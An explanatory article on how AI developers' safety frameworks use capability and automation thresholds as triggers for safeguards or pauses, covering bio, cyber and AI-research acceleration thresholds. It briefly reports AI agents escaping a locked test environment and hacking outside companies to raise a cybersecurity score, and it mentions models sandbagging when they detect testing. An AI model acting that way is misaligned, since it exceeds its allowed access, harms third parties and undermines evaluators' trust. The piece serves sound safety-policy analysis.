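# Capability and automation-share thresholds as triggers in AI pause and safety frameworks

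## What a trigger is and how AI frameworks came to use them

In AI safety policy, a trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to act when a measured quantity passes a set value, for example by adding safeguards, holding back a release or stopping training. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have put such rules into their safety frameworks, the public documents in which they explain how they will handle the dangers of more capable models. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of those companies asked for tools to slow the whole field, in case AI systems take over the work of building AI. Somebody would have to know when to start such a slowdown, just as each company has to know when to act under its own framework.

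### One commitment, taken apart

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the basic form an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain protections are in place. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives an example based on the fear that an AI model could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so put such weapons within reach of far more people. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that even a determined user cannot get this help from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who obtains them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

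Applying that rule means settling six things: the quantity, the test, the value, who decides, what follows, and what lifts the restriction.

The quantity in this case is the model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This depends on the person as well as the model, and nobody can test it directly, so testers need a substitute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes one in its fill-in-the-blanks template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Testers give technical non-experts harmless tasks that require the same skills as weapon-making, and compare their performance with and without the model's help.

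The trigger value "a substantial chance" is not a number, so two honest testers could read it differently. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set a number for another danger in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It treated an overall success rate of 50% on a fixed list of tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself without human help (Anthropic, 2023). Anyone with the test results can check a figure like that, but choosing 50% rather than 30% is still a judgement.

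Who decides matters most when the results are unclear. Under METR's template, the developer writes a report, and an internal committee and an outside organisation review it before ruling on which capabilities the model lacks. If the developer cannot show reasonably strong evidence that a capability is absent, the template requires it to act as though the model has that capability.

In Karnofsky's example, the trigger requires the two protections already described, and a developer that cannot provide them should not release or even store the model until it can. Under METR's template, a developer that cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its tests halts frontier development until it can. Restrictions could also ease under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which let a model drop to a lower safety level if society's defences improved or the dangerous information became widely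 available anyway. A competitor's equally dangerous model did not count as a reason, because Anthropic feared a race to the bottom.

### Threshold, indicator and warning line

The threshold is the ability to guide a novice to a weapon. No test score is the same thing as that ability, so a developer needs an indicator, a result it will accept as evidence that a model has reached the threshold. METR describes indicators as the developer's best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. A warning line is a lower score, set so that the developer can be confident that any model scoring below it has not reached the threshold.

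METR's template lists scores on BioLP-Bench, a test on biology laboratory protocols, of 38.4% for an average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 model and 20% for its GPT-4o. It recommends a first screening threshold well below all three but leaves the figure blank. If a developer set it at 15%, a model that scored 10% would need no further biological testing for the moment. A model that scored 25% would need the slow and expensive tests, although its score would not show that it can help anyone build a weapon.

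A model that cannot do a task needed to build a weapon very likely cannot help with the whole weapon, whereas a model that can do the task may still fail at the rest. But the failure is good evidence only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, which is called elicitation. METR wants testers to retrain the model for harmful tasks and give it the best tools and prompts they can find, as someone who stole the weights might.

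When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, the typical evaluation was far easier than anything a model would need to do to pose a catastrophic risk. Such tests are reassuring while models fail them, but much less useful once models pass. The paper proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests anyone could run in principle. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Because these tests are expensive, the paper treats them partly as a backstop.

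### What a trigger can measure, and what it can set off

Triggers are usually based on capability, but those aimed at AI research can also use research speed-up or automation share. Research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress is with AI assistance than it would be without it. Automation share is the fraction of a company's AI development work that AI systems do, measured by a stated method.

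Anthropic's figures show why an automation share should not be confused with a research speed-up. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported an automation share for code: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic considers almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the truth to be somewhat lower. A trigger set at "five times" would have fired on the code count but not on the poll. Neither figure measures research speed-up, because people can produce four times as much work while a shortage of chips holds back progress.

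A trigger can also rest on inputs, especially training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Compute has the advantage that a developer knows it before the model exists. But a finished model can improve without a new training run, through better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. To account for this, METR's template uses compute only to schedule tests. A developer repeats the tests for any model with at least four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one it tested, and every six months regardless.

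The possible consequences, from the mildest to the most severe, are roughly these:

1. Heavier testing, with nothing else changed.
2. Added safeguards, such as filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, and tighter security around its weights.
3. A delayed release, or one limited to verified users.
4. Limits on use inside the company. For a model that can automate AI research, METR's template requires a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence, before staff may put it to work.
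5. A halt to training until the missing protections exist.
6. A halt with no foreseeable end. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) kept this for systems that might cause human extinction or automate AI research, since protection against those might need scientific advances that nobody can schedule.

### From the pause letter to the company frameworks

The best-known early call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had no measured trigger. The open letter, dated 22 March, has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The consequence and minimum duration were clear, but the pause was to begin immediately, regardless of any test result.

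Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not define a model's "power". The institute replied within days, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that most researchers regard total training computation as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. In the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of September 2025, the signatories call for a prohibition with no end date. They want it to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but they do not say how either would be measured.

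*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that the calls for a moratorium were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Companies began to write that link down in September 2023. Anthropic published its policy on the 19th and credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with originating the approach. METR published its own account a week later. Its case for what it called responsible scaling policies was as much political as technical. People who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think the worry is premature can accept the same rule, because it stops development only if the danger appears. METR added, in brackets, that the evaluations must be accurate enough. That condition matters a good deal,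 because the two camps will argue about the evaluations if they do not trust them.

METR acknowledged other weaknesses. It said the science of such tests was very new and might never yield measures that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. Careful developers might also slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. For that case, METR proposed that a developer that had exhausted other remedies could continue despite the danger if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

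Anthropic based the structure of its framework on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at the second AI Safety Level, defined a third, and promised to define the fourth before training any model at the third. It also committed to pausing whenever it was able to build a model but could not meet the safety requirements for that model's level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded risks from low to critical. According to Karnofsky's summary of the version at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Google DeepMind had also published a framework by mid-2024, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have one by the 2025 AI summit in France.

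### The turn to AI that builds AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which may then do the same job faster. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It became the central worry partly because it would weaken every other trigger. A warning line helps only if there is time to act between the line and the threshold, and faster progress shortens that time. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, raise the possibility that jumps as large as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed governments, could come every week or even every day. Human oversight could also weaken. If Claude produces code faster than people can read it, human review becomes the bottleneck, and a company in a race has a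 strong incentive to remove it. A model with harmful tendencies that is put in charge of building its successor could then undermine the safeguards its developers had planned.

Most of the evidence that this is close comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic gave its agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

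Fist and Khan note that automation might not speed up progress much because of computing shortages and diminishing returns to research effort, and because gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not transfer to messier work. They also note that Anthropic's own data put its recent Mythos models on a higher trend line, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The worry is therefore more about where the trends lead than about a speed-up that outsiders can already see.

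Events in the summer of 2026 still strengthened the argument. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

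On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures that day, and the total later passed 1,300. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which echoes METR's earlier worry about careless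 rivals.

Judged by the six parts of a trigger, the 2026 letter is nearly the reverse of the 2023 letter. It identifies the activity to watch, automated AI development, but leaves the test, the value and the consequence for later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the letter's strength because people who disagree about when to act can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprints, thinks the wording is much too soft. He argues that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about it as they do about AI.

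Others wanted to move faster. In September the state legislators behind three American AI safety laws urged the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Fist and Khan want policymakers first to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and to base thresholds on rigorous analysis. They hope, much as METR did in 2023, that concrete thresholds will let opposing camps compromise, since the camps disagree partly about how much automation is possible. They leave open whether the limit should apply to research above a certain speed or to work towards particular capabilities, and how long policymakers have to choose.

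## Writing a capability threshold: from a feared harm to a test result

Writing a capability threshold takes four steps. The developer describes the harm and who would cause it, states the ability that would make the harm possible, chooses tests to stand in for that ability, and decides in advance how to read the results. This section uses two of OpenAI's thresholds as examples, one about a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon and one about a model that can break into well-defended computer systems by itself.

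### The harm and who would cause it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. METR suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Both definitions set the number of deaths in the thousands, but their dollar figures differ about a hundredfold. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe under METR's definition but not as severe harm under OpenAI's.

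OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to track it. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because it cannot fully study their development outside classified settings. This is an awkward result of requiring measurability, because a grave danger can be hard for a company to test.

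The feared biological harm is an increase in attacks with known biological agents by terrorists or other non-state groups, and the worry is about novices. For the cyber threshold, OpenAI fears that a single attacker, possibly the model itself, could hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, describes plans for both malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. The biological tests therefore have to measure how much a model adds to what a person can do, while the cyber tests have to measure what the model can do without help.

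### The ability, in the companies' words

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. For biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened systems without human help.

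This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI was still using the old cyber definition in September, and no replacement seems to have appeared by December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safety measures for each stage from research to public release. The company also has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

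Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. The CB-1 wording below follows *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary from April 2026. Anthropic revised the policy on 26 May, but the only threshold it reported changing was CB-2, so CB-1 presumably stands. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes the new CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets a warning line, which it calls an alert threshold, below each. The table gives the cyber level that Google used to judge its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, as described by Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

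| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Words that decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Help people with a basic technical background create known threats, beyond what 2021 tools allowed | "meaningful", "novice" |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological one from start to finish without human intervention | "enable", "highly dangerous", "novel" |
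| Anthropic CB-1 | Give people with, say, an undergraduate science degree significant help to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could well be catastrophic | "significantly", "basic", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | "functionally substitute", "world-leading" |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
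| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025) | Help significantly with high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost or resources at least tenfold | "significantly", "high-impact" |

Two honest assessors could apply any of these and disagree. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory exercise without a model and 15% complete it with one. An assessor who thinks about the number of attacks would call that meaningful, because 50% more novices can now complete the exercise. The other could point out that 85% still fail and that the exercise is only one part of making a weapon. They might also disagree about who counts as a novice. A biology graduate and a software engineer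 both have technical backgrounds, but OpenAI asks for a "relevant" one, and the model may help the two by very different amounts.

In the cyber example, it is unclear what counts as "many". OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a browser and an operating system, both hardened. In the browser, the model chained exploits to escape the protective sandbox and run commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. One assessor could argue that a model able to defeat those two will defeat many other systems, while another could argue that two products are not many critical systems and that the software in a power station or a hospital is a different sort of target. OpenAI took the first view, which seems more prudent, though the definition does not require it.

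The tenfold cost reduction in Google's wording is less firm than it looks, because it depends on estimates of what an attack would cost with and without the model. Attackers rarely disclose what they spend, and assessors may count different things. If one includes the years an attacker spent learning the trade and another counts only the weeks spent on the attack, they could easily disagree about whether the reduction reaches tenfold.

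The change to CB-2 shows that rewording a threshold can change which models cross it. The earlier version covered models that help moderately resourced teams that already have expert support. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic describes the new version as a clarification, not a change of substance. But a model might let a competent team finish in a month what used to take a year, while the team still needs a leading specialist for the hardest part. There was a good case that such a model crossed the threshold under the old wording, but there is hardly any under the new one.

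### Choosing the tests

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. The first is automated tests, which it can run on every model the framework covers. These have "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. The second is slower investigations, called deep dives, which can include laboratory studies, attacks by human experts and assessments by outside organisations. To elicit a model's capabilities, OpenAI uses the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better elicitation method. A model might also perform below its ability if it can detect that it is being tested.

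For the biological example, the automated tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon through acquiring materials to releasing it. Some measure how useful the model's information would be, for instance in troubleshooting lab work, and others check whether the model can use tools directly, such as to order materials online. OpenAI relies on the biological tests to judge the whole category, including chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Prioritizing biology is sensible, but biological test results are weak evidence of what a model can do with chemical weapons.

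A model can also give good answers without enabling a novice to succeed. *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. One reason it gives is that the model's specific, usable information saved even experts a lot of time. CB-1, however, is about people with basic training, who may ruin a month's work by following the one bad instruction in ten that an expert could spot and ignore. The time saved for experts makes it more likely that the model helps novices, but doesn't measure that help.

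The cyber tests come closer to the feared act, because a tester can let the model attack real software in a closed environment. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and while working on them it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finding them is stronger evidence about the threshold than the perfect score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and a benchmark of known ones tests that ability only indirectly.

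### What a laboratory trial found

The most direct test of the biological threshold, included in METR's template, compares novices working with and without a model. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in a laboratory and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic material.

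Roughly four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with roughly five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the true completion rate.

The individual tasks provide more evidence because more people completed them. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them. If the 1.4 estimate were right and applied independently at each step, success on three steps in a row would be about 2.7 times as likely. The completion rates show no sign of such an increase, but with so few completions they could hardly have confirmed it or ruled it out.

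The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence on whether the help was "meaningful" in OpenAI's sense. The control group had the internet of 2025, while OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021. The tasks also left out acquiring and releasing a dangerous agent, and volunteers may be less persistent than someone intent on mass murder. The trial cannot show that the models of December 2026 fall below a threshold, because they are far more capable than the ones it used.

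OpenAI did not wait for evidence of this kind. It rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, High for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That put the model over the threshold in the same summer that the best direct experiment found no clear effect. The rating and the finding are compatible if OpenAI acted on a reasonable suspicion, while the experiment was designed to detect a demonstrable effect. The last of the four steps is to decide which standard should count.

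### Deciding how to read the results

Suppose a developer's only evidence is the estimate of 1.4 with its wide interval. If the rule requires added safeguards once tests have shown that the model helps novices, the developer does not have to add them, because the interval includes the possibility of no effect. If the rule requires them unless tests have shown that the model does not help, as METR's template does, the developer must add them, because the interval also includes a doubling. The two rules differ only in the burden of proof, which probably affects the outcome more than the choice between "meaningful" and "significant".

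OpenAI's written rule is looser than either. Test scores inform the decision, but the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects its recommendations. This discretion lets decision-makers discount a flawed test, but it also means that an outsider could not work out the decision from the scores alone.

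In practice, OpenAI has leaned towards caution in cybersecurity. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it treated one that way for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical after preliminary tests and expert assessments. The company tightened security on that basis, more than three weeks before concluding that the model had reached the level. "Cannot rule out" is a usable rule because staff know what to do even when the results are still unclear, as they usually are.

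Google deals with the same uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below the critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and said that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. It sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. An alert that comes too early does little harm, so Google can act on one without first settling exactly what "significantly" means.

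### Numbers or descriptions

Precise numbers, such as the 50% in Anthropic's first policy, let anyone who sees the test results check whether the company kept its word. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains no such scores. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework says almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI issues with each model. Its author doubts that this amounts to much of a commitment. Numbers would also make it harder to change a threshold quietly, since moving it from 60% to 80% is more obvious than replacing one description of expertise with another.

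The usual reply is that precise tests soon become outdated, and recent scores support this. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. A trigger set at 50% in August would have fired within three months, but OpenAI would still not have known whether its model could attack a hardened target. Biology tests are becoming outdated too. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, METR lists human experts at 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, at 73.1%. Once models match the experts, the test can no longer show which of them are dangerous and which merely give good advice.

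Descriptions of a capability last longer than thresholds tied to a particular test. "Without human intervention" will mean the same thing in five years, whatever happens to ExploitBench. But descriptions last partly because they leave so much to the judgment of the person applying them, and even the company that wrote them can find them hard to apply. By the time Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, it had reportedly found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected.

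Scores should not be written permanently into a policy, because tests go out of date, but that is a poor reason to have no scores. METR's template keeps the threshold in the policy and puts the scores in a separate public document, where the developer has to record and justify every change. It also allows a warning line based on how much a model improves human performance, which should stay useful longer than a percentage on a fixed list of questions. This seems the best available arrangement, provided the developer sets each score before it sees the new model's results. Otherwise, the developer could drop a test as out of date because the new model's result was inconvenient.

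It leaves open who should choose the scores. Newman and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone what is safe enough, and point out that food and drug makers do not. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set and check the thresholds. This would not make "significant" more precise, but people outside the company that wants to release the model would help decide what it means.

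OpenAI has since suggested basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests, in a post on 30 November 2026 reported in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. It is precise and, unlike an exam, has no pass mark for models to outgrow. Companies could compare their figures if they agreed on the same text and scoring method. But perplexity measures general ability and has no direct connection to the risk from a novice in a laboratory or a flaw in a browser. Someone would still have to work out which value indicates either danger, and that would require the kinds of test that perplexity was meant to supplement.

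## Thresholds on how much AI speeds up AI research

A threshold on AI research concerns how much AI speeds up development of the next model. Faster development leaves less time to act on the other thresholds, such as the biological and cyber ones, which concern what a model could do, or help someone do, in the outside world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have AI research thresholds, but they differ on how much acceleration is too much and what should happen at that point.

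### What the three companies have written

The table gives the latest available wording from OpenAI (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026).

| Threshold | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | The effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against 2024 | Tighter security |
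| OpenAI Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months" | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments and an externally reviewed report |
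| Anthropic, acceleration | Anthropic sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause | The same |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Google's security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | The same, with security level 4 recommended for the whole industry |

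Google gives no number for "substantially", so two assessors could agree on the rate of progress and still disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might replace one small team long before it could replace them all.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase, so the test requires that much in a single year. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

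Anthropic has also changed the baseline. In February 2026 it compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Under the July wording, progress must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. This guards against mistaking an ordinary good year for an acceleration. But Anthropic estimates the expected rate itself, and a higher estimate makes the threshold harder to reach.

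Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a stop to development. Google states that further development does not require its deployment safeguards, and Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

### Early signs and late ones

OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator, meaning that it shows what a model could do for research, ideally before the company has started using the model that way. The fivefold speed-up is a lagging indicator in OpenAI's terms because it shows how much the pace of progress has already changed.

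A leading indicator is useful only if the company sets it low enough. A threshold that requires a model to do research better than any person gives little early warning, because far weaker models could already have sped up the work. OpenAI's High level, which describes a model comparable to a mid-career assistant, comes earlier but requires only better security.

Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The July policy has no entry-level threshold, only one for replacing the entire research staff. In that policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences.

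Lagging indicators have the opposite fault. They measure the faster progress that people fear, but only once it has begun. Anthropic's acceleration test partly avoids this because it also applies when the company expects the doubling but has not yet seen it.

### The fivefold test

According to one published criticism, OpenAI's lagging indicator would be triggered only after roughly three years' worth of progress at the old rate. The calculation assumes that "several months" means six, and that the pace jumps immediately to five times normal and stays there. Six months at that pace gives 30 months' worth of progress, so the estimate should be about two and a half years.

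In its example, OpenAI treats the step from its o1 model to o3 as one generation and imagines AI cutting the time for such a step from 20 weeks, the 2024 pace, to four weeks. Six months at the faster pace would bring six or seven such steps before the trigger took effect.

The result depends heavily on what "several" means. Three months would give 15 months' worth of progress, and nine months would give almost four years' worth. The other two assumptions favor OpenAI. If the pace rose steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, it would average three times normal, and three years' worth of progress would have passed before the six months began. If the pace kept rising from fivefold to tenfold during those six months, they would add almost four more years' worth.

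On a reading more favourable to OpenAI, "sustainably" could mean that the company judges that it could keep up the pace, in which case the trigger might fire after the first four-week generation. The leading indicator could also fire first, since either indicator is enough. OpenAI should say which reading it intends, because the difference is between 20 weeks' worth of progress and several years' worth.

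The same critic argues that nobody can measure whether the fivefold threshold has been met. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. Even the best-studied trend, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for pre-training, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that this compute halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). The critic concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be hidden within the measurement error.

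That goes too far for this trend. Suppose a company estimates the pace before and after an acceleration, with that much proportional error in each estimate, and the two errors are independent. A measured fivefold speed-up would then have an interval from about 2.2 to 11. The company could be confident that progress had accelerated, but not that the speed-up had reached fivefold. A measured twofold speed-up would have an interval from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the pace might not have increased at all. Measurement error is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's. A lower threshold gives more time to act, but it is harder to tell when a company has crossed it.

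### Davidson's warning signs

Davidson (2025) distinguishes a dangerous capability from its warning sign in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he considers a rough research note. The dangerous capability is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means all progress that doesn't come from extra computing power, such as better algorithms, prompts and tools. If a company used to halve its training compute requirements every year, a threefold pace would cut them by a factor of eight in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without more compute, except that it would start from a model that is already extremely capable. He thinks reaching this pace would probably take AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

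His late warning sign is a doubling in the pace of software progress, meaning that a company makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less and AI is plausibly the reason. He asks for three years' worth so that a short run of luck is less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months. After a doubling, they would pause at least temporarily while they worked out what had caused it.

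AI research could accelerate from double to triple its normal pace before anyone had measured the doubling, so Davidson adds an early warning sign based on tasks. A company might give a model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them alone will not significantly speed up research. The test has to be hard enough for a pass to matter, but easy enough that a model that fails could not plausibly triple the pace of research. It does not have to predict the speed-up. If a model passes and the company still doubts the danger, a few employees could use the model in a randomised trial while development stays paused. If the company then decided to resume development, it would review that decision every month for six months.

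Davidson's late sign also appears only after three years' worth of progress, about as much as the critic objects to in OpenAI's test. The important difference is how fast the company is progressing when each threshold is met. In a month spent deciding what to do, a company makes two months of progress at the old rate if it is moving at double speed, and five months if it is moving at five times the speed. The faster it moves, the sooner its safeguards have to be ready.

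If either sign appears, Davidson wants development to pause unless the company has strong protections. Its security must withstand a well-resourced state, because a state that stole the model could make a global pause very hard to arrange. Alignment training, limits on what the AI can do and internal monitoring must together prevent a misaligned model from corrupting its successors. A responsible outside body must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. One of his lower priorities is a speed limit, under which the company would work out how fast it could advance safely with its current procedures and commit to going no faster. He also suggests using more than twice as much computing power to run AI for alignment research as for capabilities research, though he is least sure about this measure.

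### Estimating a speed-up

Google says it may use its own progress as evidence for its research thresholds, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. With biological weapons, by contrast, an attacker might try harder than the testers did.

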